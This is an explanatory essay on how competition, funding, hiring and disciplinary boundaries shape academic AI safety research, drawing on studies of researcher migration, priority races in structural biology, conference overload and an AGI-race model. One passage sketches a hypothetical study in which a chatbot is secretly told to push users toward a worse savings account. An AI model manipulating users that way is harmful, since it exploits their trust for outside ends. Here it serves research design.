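Sanders and Schneier wrote in *Nature* that some young, highly cited researchers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than some older ones. Their figure comes from *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025), which used a large database of publications to model who leaves. It compares researchers about five years into their careers whose work is among the most cited with ten-year veterans who have average citations. The groups differ in both career length and citations, so the figure doesn't show how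 much either matters alone. It is also a ratio of two probabilities that may both be small. If a typical veteran had a 0.1% chance of leaving in a given year, the younger, highly cited researcher would have a 10% chance.

Jurowetzki and colleagues claim in their abstract that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions are the most likely to leave for industry, and Akcigit and colleagues' data partly support this. After they move, these scholars' research tends to become less novel and less influential.

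Professors are leaving for AI companies too, including some from outside computer science. TuttoTech's *Le Big Tech svuotano le università* (2026), an Italian summary of an article in The Atlantic, reports that more than 80 current and former professors are at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's recruits include an economist from Stanford and a philosopher from the University of Texas, the kind of people a computer scientist would need for interdisciplinary safety work on campus.

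Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most professors who take leave to work in industry to stay there rather than return with what they have learned, according to *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese article by 张 based on reporting by The Information. Gonzalez said it would be very hard to go back to working with graduate students who have little equipment after having access to a company's resources.

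### The case for staying

Bharat Chandar of Stanford and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas chose not to work at AI companies, and they worry about who will understand AI well enough to govern it. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), they argue that expertise in AI brings power, and that this power is concentrating in a few companies as their colleagues leave academia. They acknowledge that staying has disadvantages. Company researchers use models that are months ahead of anything the public can get, and the median researcher at OpenAI has AI agents doing the equivalent of 3.1 days of human work for each working day. Academics who stay keep their independence but see new problems later.

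Independent research matters more when companies restrict what their staff publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for anything unflattering, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared. Another former researcher there said that claims about how good AI will be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. Both accounts are anonymous and concern one company. If they are right, some safety results will come out only if people outside the company look for them.

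Bengio went further in an open letter in October 2026, telling the researchers he had trained, and those who had learned from his work, that anyone who puts safety first should quit the leading AI companies. He admitted that he had played down colleagues' warnings for years because he didn't want to believe that his life's work could do harm. The letter is mainly about conscience, and it doesn't solve the problem that safety researchers may need access to the systems they are worried about.

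Sanders and Schneier want universities to compete with companies on intellectual freedom instead of trying to match their pay. They cite studies which found that people accept salaries about 20% lower in industry research jobs that allow publication than in jobs that forbid it. But someone who gives up a 63% pay rise accepts about 39% less than they could earn, nearly twice the discount that researchers seem to accept for the freedom to publish. The strategy will therefore keep the people who value freedom more than average.

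Sanders and Schneier also suggest raising the pay of students and postdocs, limiting the pay of star professors, and giving credit towards tenure for advising governments and maintaining free software. The tenure credit would help many safety researchers, whose work is often intended for regulators or developers.

### Who pays for university safety research

Public funding for academic AI research is tiny compared with company spending. According to Klyman and colleagues, the AI industry invested $340 billion worldwide in 2021, more than 225 times the $1.5 billion that US government agencies gave to academic AI research that year. The comparison is a little unfair, since the industry figure is global and includes the cost of building products, while the government figure covers only research in the US. But the gap has probably grown. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent $380 billion on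 AI in 2025, according to Sanders and Schneier, who expected $650 billion in 2026.

Money specifically for safety comes largely from philanthropy, because federal agencies have shown limited interest in alignment. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is a foundation with roots in effective altruism. It is the main funder of Transformer, which reported in late 2025 that the foundation had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for the effects of very powerful AI. That is a little over $100 million a year, or about 7% of what US agencies gave academic AI research in 2021. The recipients include non-profits and individuals, so universities received only part of the money.

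Other programmes have been smaller. In 2023 the NSF started a $20 million programme on the safety of systems that learn from data, partly funded by Open Philanthropy. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, announced $10 million for AI safety science in February 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025. Sums like these can support dozens of university projects, but each is tiny compared with a large AI company's budget.

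Federal research funding is also vulnerable to politics. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the NSF's budget by more than half, although Congress kept most of the money for 2026. Sanders and Schneier describe heavy losses of federal funding across American universities. A general cut would hurt both capability and safety research at universities, but capability researchers can turn to companies more easily than lawyers or philosophers who work on AI safety can.

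### Whether company involvement narrows research

Companies take part in a large share of published AI research. Miserocchi and colleagues find that over 45% of AI conference papers have a company researcher as an author. Among the 100 highly cited papers that Birhane and colleagues studied, the share with company authors or funding rose from 45% in 2008 and 2009 to 79% in 2018 and 2019.

The best-known evidence that industry influence narrows AI research is *A Narrowing of AI Research?*, a 2020 study by Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos. They measured the variety of topics in AI preprints by analysing the text. Variety had stopped growing in the years before the study, and research involving companies was less varied than academic research but more influential. Company researchers specialised in deep learning that needed a lot of data and computing power,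 and worked less on other methods, AI ethics and uses such as health. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) treats this narrowing as one sign of a wider shift in which companies have come to set the norms of AI research.

The study supports the claim that companies favour certain methods, but it can't show that company money changed what academics did. Companies may simply hire and fund people who already work on deep learning, and academics had their own reason to take it up because it worked. The study is also from 2020, before nearly all the growth in safety papers. Its finding about ethics fits the later counts by Strauss and colleagues, in which universities did most of the research on ethics and bias. Its finding about variety is weak evidence about alignment, which was barely a topic at the main conferences in 2020.

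Papers by company authors also do well on academic measures of success. Miserocchi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Liang and others, which found that academic AI researchers were more likely to produce novel work, while company researchers got more citations. A student who looks to the most cited papers for examples of success will therefore see a lot of company research.

### Towards capability or towards safety

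Company influence could pull universities towards capability research. Companies sell capable systems, hire students who publish at the main conferences, and pay for the computing power that large experiments need. But they also hire people to work on safety. In data from Strauss and colleagues, safety makes up a larger share of companies' published generative AI papers than of universities'. According to TuttoTech, the research companies still publish tends to be about safety rather than the abilities of their best models. A student who hopes to work at Anthropic might well decide to write about alignment training. The pull towards company research is strong, but it includes a pull towards the kinds of safety research that companies do.

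Safety's share of papers at the main conferences has grown quickly since 2022, and the release of ChatGPT late that year explains this better than universities' lack of computing power does. ChatGPT gave academics a powerful system that they could test cheaply, and it made many more people care about the results. A lack of computing power could also push universities towards safety, because academics who can't build a leading model can still test one. But most academics already couldn't build leading models by 2020, and safety's share barely changed in the next two years.

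Having few GPUs favours projects that need little computing power, but not safety research in particular. Many of these projects are capability research, such as making small models faster or inventing training methods that companies later use on large ones. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California was working on training methods for small open models before he joined Google DeepMind in March 2026.

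Computing power probably affects what kind of safety research academics do more than how much they do. This can be tested, because Harvard, Princeton and the University of Texas announced purchases of hundreds of H100 chips in 2023 and 2024. If a shortage of computing power pushes academics towards safety, the share of research papers that are about safety should since have grown more slowly at those universities than at similar ones that bought none.

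## Whether competition discourages collaboration

AI researchers compete for processors, for jobs, and to publish first. Scientists give most of the credit for a discovery to whoever publishes it first, a convention known as the priority rule. In 1957, the sociologist Robert Merton explained that scientists care so much about priority because they can't own a discovery as an inventor owns a patent, and can only be recognized for making it. Newton and Leibniz fought over the credit for calculus, and Darwin was distraught to receive a manuscript from Alfred Wallace that closely resembled his own unpublished theory.

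The rule gives scientists a reason to work hard on problems that won't make them rich, and to publish their results promptly. It also gives them reasons to rush and to keep secrets. A rival might publish while they run extra checks, and describing unfinished work at a conference could help that rival finish. A partner from another group might leak the idea, and a partner from another discipline will probably slow the project down. But the rule can also encourage collaboration, because a larger team may finish sooner and rivals who work together no longer have to beat each other. Theory alone can't settle which effect is stronger.

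### What it costs to come second

The best measurements come from biology. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied researchers who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Each problem has one right answer, so two teams working on the same protein are doing nearly the same project. Journals require these teams to upload their results to a public database, the Protein Data Bank, where they usually stay hidden for two to six months, until the paper comes out. If two teams upload the same protein before either result is public, they have been racing, often without knowing it. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

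| Outcome for the team that came second | Difference from the winner |
|---|---|
| Chance of publishing the paper | 2.6% lower |
| Chance of a top-ten journal | Nearly 20% lower |
| Citations to the paper | 21% fewer |
| Chance of being in the year's most cited 10% | 24% lower |
| Citations to the scientists' later work | 20% fewer |

The paper that loses a race to publish still gets 44% of the two papers' combined citations. The citation gap shrinks to 4% when Hill and Stein compare papers within the same journal, so most of it comes from differences in where the papers are published. Newcomers who lose a race get 34% fewer citations to their later work, compared with 16% fewer for veterans. The winners may have been slightly better scientists, which would make the true penalty smaller, although Hill and Stein found the results of races hard to predict from the teams' experience and prestige.

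Structural biologists greatly overestimate the danger of being scooped. Hill and Stein asked 822 of them to imagine that they had just submitted a paper. On average, they put the chance of a rival publishing first at 27%, compared with about 3% estimated from the database. They expected to lose 59% of the paper's citations if that happened, but the actual loss was 21%. Multiplying chance by penalty gives an expected loss of about 16% of a paper's citations by the scientists' estimates and 0.6% by the data. If fear of rivals makes scientists secretive, better information about the risk might make them more open, even if the rewards stayed the same.

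### How competition affects speed and quality

Hill and Stein's other study, *Race to the Bottom* (2025), tests whether races to publish first produce worse science. In their model, a project gets better the longer a team works on it, but the risk that someone else publishes first also grows. The most promising projects attract the most rivals, so the model predicts that scientists will rush the most important work.

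The Protein Data Bank makes this testable because it records how sharp each structure is and how well it fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein used facts known in advance, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how many citations each structure would receive. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. Structures at the 90th percentile were 60% more likely to be in a race. Teams finished these structures more than two months sooner, and the structures' quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

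Promising proteins might be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein used the structural genomics consortia as a comparison group. The consortia receive federal money to map a wide variety of proteins and publish papers on only about a fifth of them, so their scientists have less reason to care about being first. Their structures were also lower in quality for more promising proteins, but the decline was much less steep. The difference between the two groups suggests that competition lowers the quality of promising structures by 0.4 standard deviations and shortens the work on them by about four months, or 20%. Hill and Stein regard 0.4 as a cautious estimate because the consortia may also care a little about being first.

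They also ran an experiment with hypothetical projects. Structural biologists who read that a rival was very likely said they would submit in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those who read that a rival was unlikely. The first group planned 3.4% fewer checks. Across the wider survey of 8,237 scientists, competition shortened the planned time in every field and reduced the planned checks in nearly all of them. The fields ranged from ecology to social psychology but didn't include computer science.

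### Which parts carry over to AI

According to Hill and Stein, the same thing could happen in another field only if researchers agreed in advance on which projects were promising, coming second carried a real penalty, and spending less time on a project made the work worse.

Capability researchers largely agree on what is worth doing because they share benchmarks. Much interdisciplinary safety work lacks that agreement, so competition to publish first should be weaker there. Nobody seems to have measured the penalty for publishing second in AI, but it could be smaller than in biology because two AI papers with the same basic idea can use different methods and data. How much extra time improves a paper depends on the project. A researcher testing a defence against attacks will usually learn more from another month of attacks, whereas a clever new idea may not improve much with waiting.

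Preprints are the biggest difference between structural biology and machine learning. In Hill and Stein's survey, 80% of the structural biologists rarely or never circulated a paper before a journal published it. Machine-learning researchers routinely post theirs online within days of finishing, so two groups are much less likely to spend months after finishing without knowing about each other. However, Jones (2026) reports in *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?* that arXiv, the largest preprint server, has decided to cap the number of papers each person can submit.

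Posting papers early shifts the competition to be first to an earlier stage but doesn't end it. Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021), in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, simulated scientists who copy whichever habits succeed. When the first result got the credit, these scientists came to use smaller samples, and their findings became less reliable. Faster publication could make this worse, because it removes some of the fixed time and effort per study that discourages people from running many small ones. The equivalent in machine learning would be testing a method on one dataset, or reporting a single training run when luck could explain the improvement. In the simulation, giving more credit to the second team reduced the harm. Some biology journals already do this by accepting papers for a period after a rival has published.

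### Submissions and reviewing at the main conferences

The number of papers competing for attention in AI has grown enormously.

| Conference | Submissions |
|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | 9,467 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 30,709 |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 |
| ICML 2026 | Over 33,000 |
| ICLR 2027 | Expected to exceed 60,000 |

*Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) gives the first two figures, and *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) gives the third and last figures. ICLR's total (2026) is its own and counts only valid submissions. The ICML figure comes from argmin's *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*. Resubmitted papers can appear in the table more than once.

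Individual output has risen too. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!*, divided the number of AI papers in CSRankings by the number of AI professors, counting someone who works in two areas as half a professor in each. The result more than doubled in a decade to over 4.5 papers per professor a year, more than twice the rate in other parts of computer science. Professors aren't necessarily working harder, because one who supervises twice as many students can put out twice as many papers.

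Chen, Duan and colleagues argue that the pressure makes researchers anxious and that anxiety hinders open collaboration. They have some evidence of unhappiness, since 71% of the posts about conferences in 405 threads on a machine-learning forum were negative. But people with a complaint are more likely to post. The study also has no measure of collaboration, so the claim that anxiety hinders it is a guess.

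Reviewing also takes time that researchers could spend on joint projects. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that reviewing for NeurIPS 2026 took 184,000 hours, or 92 working years, assuming three reviews per paper and two hours per review. But the 18,054 reviewers for ICLR 2026 wrote only about four reviews each, which comes to a little over eight hours at the same rate. Even someone who reviews for all three main conferences would lose only a few working days a year to reading and writing reviews, which seems too little to stop a collaboration.

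Unpredictable decisions may matter more. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS gave a sample of papers to two separate committees, and each time the second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted. In a simulation that Arbuzov and colleagues fitted to these experiments, a paper whose true quality puts it just inside the top quarter has about an even chance of acceptance. An unlucky rejection delays publication by months, and Chen, Duan and colleagues say that a paper often no longer seems new enough by the time its authors resubmit it. Researchers on a slow project therefore risk being overtaken by a rival both while they do the work and while they wait for another decision.

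### Co-authors within a field and between fields

It is still an open question whether AI researchers who face more competition collaborate less. Hill and Stein mention reduced collaboration only as a possible effect, and in a policy brief they cite other researchers' worries that competition has made science more secretive.

Their protein data contain a hint that competition keeps teams small. The consortia that care less about being first list an average of 8.1 authors per structure, compared with 4.6 for everyone else. But the government funded these consortia to work on a large scale, which could explain the difference by itself.

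In AI, the most obvious evidence suggests that competition doesn't discourage collaboration. Papers with many authors are normal, and author lists have grown along with the competition, which shouldn't have happened if fear of rivals stopped people from working together at all. Machine-learning researchers also have a selfish reason to join other people's projects, since each author can usually list a shared paper as a full publication.

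Some of this collaboration involves little joint work. *Position: Want Better ML Reviews?* (Zhong, 2026) reports how many papers the most prolific authors submitted to ICLR 2025. In this field, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last author usually leads the group.

| Place in each ranking | As first author | As last author | In any position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 7 | 34 | 42 |
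| 50th | 3 | 11 | 17 |
| 100th | 3 | 8 | 14 |

Nobody can contribute much to each of 42 papers for one deadline. Zhong suspects that many of these authors played minor roles and would take their names off papers if conferences imposed strict limits. The author lists therefore show that competition hasn't stopped people from sharing credit, but they are a poor measure of how much people share ideas.

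Conferences have started to treat co-authorship as something people might abuse. For 2027, ICLR allows authors at most one paper that has no co-author qualified to review. About a fifth of its 2026 submissions had no qualified reviewer among their authors. According to Arbuzov and colleagues, the restriction applies to authors who have never published at a major venue. A newcomer could get around it by adding an experienced researcher's name, which is one reason ICLR also limits each author to 20 papers, compared with five at the theory conference STOC.

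These rules could help or hurt interdisciplinary safety work. A law professor and a philosopher with no machine-learning record can submit one paper by themselves, but they need an experienced partner to submit a second. That partner might improve the research or only lend a name. The cap of 20 will rarely matter, since fewer than 0.2% of ICLR's authors exceeded that number in the previous round.

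Working with another discipline usually takes longer than adding another machine-learning researcher. In the invented example from the discussion of tenure, the capability project lasted four months and the interdisciplinary safety project lasted ten. If a rival has a 3% chance of publishing the same idea each month, the chance of being beaten to publication is about 11% for the capability project and 26% for the safety project.

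| Project | Monthly risk | Chance that a rival publishes first | Expected loss of citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | 3% | 11.5% | 2.4% |
| Ten months | 3% | 26.3% | 5.5% |
| Ten months, fewer rivals | 1% | 9.6% | 2.0% |

The last column uses the 21% penalty from structural biology. With equal competition, the longer project is more than twice as risky, though the expected loss is still small. If the penalty were the 59% that scientists imagine, the expected losses in the first two rows would rise to 6.8% and 15.5%, which might deter someone.

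The third row is probably closer to the truth for interdisciplinary work, because few researchers compete in it. The main conferences have accepted about 25 times as many papers on interpretability as on policy and governance, so a computer scientist who wants to avoid a race has a reason to work with a lawyer. Competition for priority is therefore a poor explanation for the shortage of interdisciplinary safety papers. It better explains haste in crowded subjects, which now include several kinds of safety research.

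Competition and disciplinary boundaries could each explain the shortage of collaboration. To separate their effects, researchers would have to compare fields with equally strong boundaries but different amounts of competition.

### A model of companies racing to build AGI

Economists have studied a different kind of AI race, in which the danger is a catastrophe rather than careless research. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of tasks. Each company divides its resources between speed, which makes it more likely to build AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI.

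If a fixed pool of resources is split among more companies, each one puts a larger share of its resources into speed. The industry moves faster, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Above a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains, in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), that a company would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win.

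Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety also depends on the number of companies. More resources make AGI safer when there are few companies and more dangerous when there are many. Restricting computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry with few competitors. Companies could make the race safer by committing to go slower, if their rivals believed them, and so could a public project that put safety first.

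One of the three had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of rivals. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), players choose how tightly to restrict a technology, and the risk of catastrophe depends only on whoever restricts it least. Tighter restrictions cost nothing directly but make a player less likely to win. The temptation to loosen them is proportional to:

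α × π(N − 1) / [N(N + π)]

N is the number of players, and π is what winning is worth to the most reckless of them, on a scale where a catastrophe is a loss of 1. The last term, α, measures how much a stronger technology improves a player's chances. With π at 0.1 and α at 1, the temptation is 0.024 for two players, 0.016 for five and 0.009 for ten. Extra rivals make the race safer here because a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins. Two players are the worst case as long as π is below 1, meaning that even the most reckless player would lose more from a catastrophe than it could gain by winning. If π is above 1, adding a third player makes the race more dangerous.

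The two models give different results because they represent safety differently. In the later one, safety uses resources that could have gone into speed, and more companies means fewer resources for each. So even among companies, whether more competition means less safety depends on how many resources safety takes and who provides them.

Several of the later model's assumptions don't fit universities.

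| The company race | University research |
|---|---|
| Being first to AGI is worth an enormous amount | Many groups share the credit, and even the loser of a protein race gets 44% of the citations |
| The winner may leave its rivals behind | Groups publish their methods, so the runner-up can build on the winner's work |
| Money spent on safety slows a company down | Safety can be the subject of the research, so a group can compete by publishing on it |
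| One company's carelessness can harm everyone | Few university projects involve systems powerful enough to cause a catastrophe |
| Companies divide a fixed pool of resources | Grant programmes are often fixed in the short run, but a field that grows can attract new funders |

The last assumption fits universities best. If a grant programme has a fixed budget and more groups apply, each group might cut the slow parts of its plan to promise results sooner. But these groups would be competing for money, so the model's conclusion about catastrophe wouldn't apply. The model is a reason to worry about competition between AI companies, but it provides very little evidence about whether professors work together.

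### How competition can help

Competition gives researchers a reason to look for one another's mistakes. If one group publishes a defence against attacks on a language model, another group can publish a paper showing how to break it. This is especially useful in safety research, where the original authors may not have tried hard enough to break their own system. Close collaborators might be more reluctant to look for its flaws.

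Several independent groups can also try different approaches. If five groups each have a 10% chance of solving a problem and their chances are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one will succeed. If all five use the same method, and it works for all of them or none, the chance stays at 10%. Competition therefore helps much more when groups use different methods, but the priority rule can push them towards the same method by attracting them to the same promising projects. Clancy, in the newsletter What's New Under the Sun, likewise thinks there are good arguments for rewarding whoever is first but warns that it can be inefficient.

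Duplicated research has some value, because a second result can confirm the first. Merton collected 264 cases in which scientists had made the same discovery independently, according to lecture slides by Stein. In structural biology, later teams made up most of the quality that earlier teams had lost by rushing, but they usually had to run a new experiment, at about $120,000 each. Hill and Stein put the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. AI researchers can often check a rival's result for less money, at least when the model's parameters are public.

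## What happens to safety work that crosses disciplines

Few researchers race each other to publish AI safety work co-written with lawyers or psychologists, so most of the obstacles to such work must come from something other than competition. Suppose a psychologist, a lawyer and a computer scientist at the same university want to find out whether a chatbot manipulates its users.

The psychologist has to find a way to measure manipulation and distinguish it from ordinary persuasion. Volunteers might choose between two savings accounts after talking either to a neutral chatbot or to one secretly told to push the worse account. If 20% of people pick the worse account after the neutral conversation, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30%, they need nearly 300 volunteers in each group. They also need an ethics board's approval because they will be deceiving people.

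The lawyer knows which kinds of influence are illegal. The European Union's AI Act, for example, bans AI systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Changing someone's mind isn't enough to violate the ban, so the lawyer will want the experiment to record how much money people lose. The computer scientist builds the two chatbots, makes sure they differ only in their instructions, and trains a program to spot manipulation in the transcripts. Developers could then use that program to test their next model without recruiting another 600 people.

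Difficulties over credit start when an interdisciplinary team writes up its work. Legal scholars often write alone, and a law faculty may not know how much credit to give a colleague listed fourth of six authors on a machine-learning paper. *Possibilities for the peer review of interdisciplinary research* (2026) describes author order as contentious within disciplines and more so between them, because their conventions differ.

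No single venue suits all three careers either. Editors at a psychology journal would want the experiment, editors at a law review would want a long argument about the statute, and reviewers at a machine-learning conference would want the detection program, tested against rival programs on several models. The fairness conference FAccT might take the whole project, but the paper wouldn't count in CSRankings. The researchers could write three papers, one for each career, but then no reviewer would judge the project as a whole.

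Finding people to review the combined version is hard too. According to *Seven recommendations for scientists, universities, and funders to embrace interdisciplinarity*, even journals that specialise in interdisciplinary research struggle to find suitable reviewers, so authors wait longer or are rejected because of a poor-quality review. When the computer scientist comes up for tenure, the department will also struggle to find experts to write letters, since few outsiders can assess both the program and the legal argument.

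### The penalty in grants, papers and jobs

Evidence on how interdisciplinary research fares comes from science in general, not from AI safety. The clearest evidence of a penalty is in grant funding. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, analysed all 18,476 proposals to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme over five years. The programme funds basic research in every discipline, and applicants choose from 1,238 research fields and state what percentage of the project belongs to each.

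Bromham and colleagues turned these percentages into a score between 0 and 1, using a formula that biologists use to measure how varied the species in an area are. A project scores higher if it divides its effort evenly between fields and if the fields are far apart, so a project by biologists and artists scores above one by biochemists and geneticists. The curve that best fitted the results was:

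chance of funding = 1 / (1 + e^(1.355 + 0.403 × score))

A project in a single field therefore had about a 20.5% chance of getting a grant, and one with the maximum score had a 14.7% chance. Someone who applied once a year could expect to wait about five years for a grant in the first case and nearly seven in the second.

The pattern held in nearly all fields. Team size had little to do with it, since proposals with more investigators did slightly better. Bromham and colleagues couldn't establish the cause. Panels may lack the expertise to judge every part of a mixed proposal, or applicants may find such proposals harder to explain. The proposals may also have been weaker on average, because people from different disciplines need time to learn how to work together. The data contain no separate measure of quality to check this.

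Journal reviewers seem to be more even-handed. *Evaluating interdisciplinary research* (Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2025) examined 128,950 manuscripts submitted to 62 Institute of Physics Publishing journals between 2018 and 2022. The dataset includes rejected manuscripts, whereas most earlier work covered only published papers.

Xiang and colleagues measured how widely a paper's topic (its title and abstract) and its knowledge base (its references) ranged across disciplines. Papers one standard deviation above average for topic mixing (roughly the top sixth) had a 1.2-point lower chance of acceptance, while those equally far above average for reference mixing had a 0.9-point higher chance. The penalty for a mixed topic disappeared if the references were also mixed or if the publisher had classed the journal as interdisciplinary.

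If the same holds for AI, the three researchers would do worst with a paper that has a legal and psychological subject in its title but cites only computer scientists. Reviewers might reasonably suspect such a paper of being amateurish. But these effects are tiny compared with the role of chance in NeurIPS reviewing. They were also found in physical science and engineering journals, and they are correlations, so something else about mixed papers could explain them.

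The hiring risk of interdisciplinary research varies by discipline. In *Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines*, Zheng, Peng and colleagues (2025) studied 32,977 people who finished doctorates between 2005 and 2018 and got tenure-track posts at American universities. They scored each person's doctoral research from 0 to 1 by how far it ranged across disciplines. In the social sciences, an extra 0.1 on this scale was associated with 10.5% lower odds of a post at a university in the top 5%. In the natural sciences and engineering, the odds were 11% to 13% lower.

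Mathematics and computing were the exception, with no clear overall penalty for interdisciplinary research, so a political scientist in a joint safety project may be taking a bigger career risk than a computer scientist. But a penalty did appear in mathematics and computing among people with doctorates from the highest-ranked universities, which train a large share of future professors. The study can't show the full risk for either researcher, because it includes only people who got tenure-track jobs and leaves out those whose interdisciplinary research kept them from getting one.

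Zheng and colleagues also found some advantages. The penalty fell mainly on people who stayed in the field of their doctorate. Those who had moved to a distant field were more likely to be at a top university than those who stayed, so a philosopher who joins a computer science department might do better than a computer scientist who does some philosophy. Highly interdisciplinary people hired by top universities also tended to publish more in the long run. These universities may undervalue such candidates, or they may have hired only exceptional ones.

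### The split between safety and ethics

AI ethics researchers are obvious partners for AI safety researchers who want to study effects on people, because their field has a longer history of work with lawyers and social scientists. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship among 4,564 researchers with at least two papers on safety or ethics. Their main result, that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one community, probably describes only half of the network, though it is often applied to all of it.

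Roytburg and Miller call researchers "mixed" if their papers contain keywords from both safety and ethics, and 51% of the researchers in the network are mixed. They also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations are with other safety researchers and that the figure for ethics is 68.2%. For every 100 links between the two communities, those percentages imply 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of the 591 links, or exactly 83.1%, are within a community. The figures agree this closely only if the calculation leaves out every link to a mixed researcher.

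The rest are still separated. If they had picked partners without regard to subject, only about half of their links would have stayed within one community. The 51% may also overstate how many people actually work on both, because a safety paper counts as mixed if it uses one term from the ethics list.

Roytburg and Miller's own comparison weakens their argument that the connection between the safety and ethics communities is fragile because a few well-connected people hold it together. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, but the figure was 86.4% when they shuffled the labels at random. Removing the 100 best-connected authors did similar damage to the real and shuffled networks. So a few prolific people hold this network together whatever they work on. The better evidence for a fragile connection is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics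 pairs could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

Each side also has an intellectual complaint about the other. Many ethics researchers think that attention to remote catastrophes takes money and talent away from work on harms that are already happening, often to people with little power. Engineers complain that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a system. Changing the reward system wouldn't necessarily settle either complaint, because neither is about careers or competition.

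Silva classified the methods in abstracts from ten conferences and found that the two communities also rely on different kinds of evidence, though a paper can use more than one kind.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated scores | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internal workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on a model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
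| Systems in actual use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

The 1.1% comes to about 24 safety papers in six years, so the savings-account experiment would be unusual at most of these conferences. Harm to people or social groups is mentioned in 11% of safety abstracts, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 63 appeared at the three ethics conferences in the sample.

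Several papers found that filters for toxic language, and in one case alignment training, harm users from racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. These harms are side effects of safety measures, but the researchers described and published them as ethics. Someone who builds such filters and reads only safety papers could miss these harms. Silva's definitions put most research on social bias under ethics from the start, which partly explains why safety and ethics papers differ in subject. The definitions explain less of the difference in methods, because a study of manipulation by an advanced chatbot could also count as safety under them.

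In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) give a more inclusive picture of safety research. They searched two large databases for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", added papers by following citations from 11 influential works, read the results and kept 383. Of the eight kinds of risk they sorted these papers into, the most common was noise and outliers, such as a classifier that fails on badly labelled or unusual data. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes papers on human extinction.

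Public debate often treats AI safety as a project to prevent human extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worry that this puts off researchers who care about safety for other reasons, misleads the public, and makes people who doubt predictions of extinction resist safety measures in general. They would rather treat AI safety as a continuation of safety engineering in fields such as aviation and medicine.

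The review shows that there is plenty of peer-reviewed work on everyday failures, but the size of the field depends on how the papers were searched for. The search term "robust" brings in papers that many people would call ordinary machine learning, although Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh did drop papers without a clear safety motive. Their search ended in November 2023, before most of the growth at the main conferences, and left out the forums where much work on extreme risks appears. The papers they found also vary more in the risks they cover than in their disciplines. The most common kind designs and tests an algorithm, so adopting their definition would bring many more engineers into the field but not necessarily many more lawyers.

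### Fellowships, non-profits, forums and companies

Much safety research takes place outside universities, including at companies and at non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research. Many of these researchers post their results on LessWrong, a public forum, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Newcomers join the Alignment Forum by earning the trust of existing members, usually through posts on LessWrong. According to its moderators, having a job in alignment is not enough to be admitted.

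MATS, a fellowship with offices in Berkeley and London, is a common way into safety research. In summer 2026, it offered twelve weeks of research with a mentor, housing, a $15,000 stipend (equivalent to $65,000 a year) and $12,000 to spend on computing power. The programme grew from 63 fellows and 20 mentors in winter 2023-24 (*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*) to 87 fellows and more than 50 mentors in winter 2026 (MATS, 2026). Transformer reported in late 2025 that applications had grown about twentyfold in three years and that MATS was nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

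Supporters of this system mostly talk about speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a very long time at the frontier of AI. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, another non-profit, pointed out that people who expect artificial general intelligence within two years may not want to spend part of that time writing papers. Their choice makes sense if they are right about the timeline, but if they are wrong, they will have left less work that others can check and build on.

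Access to models is another reason to leave academia, mainly for a company. David Krueger of the University of Montreal said research can feel less relevant when researchers can't get inside the best models. But access varies within companies, and some employees told the publication Transformer they had little more than academics do.

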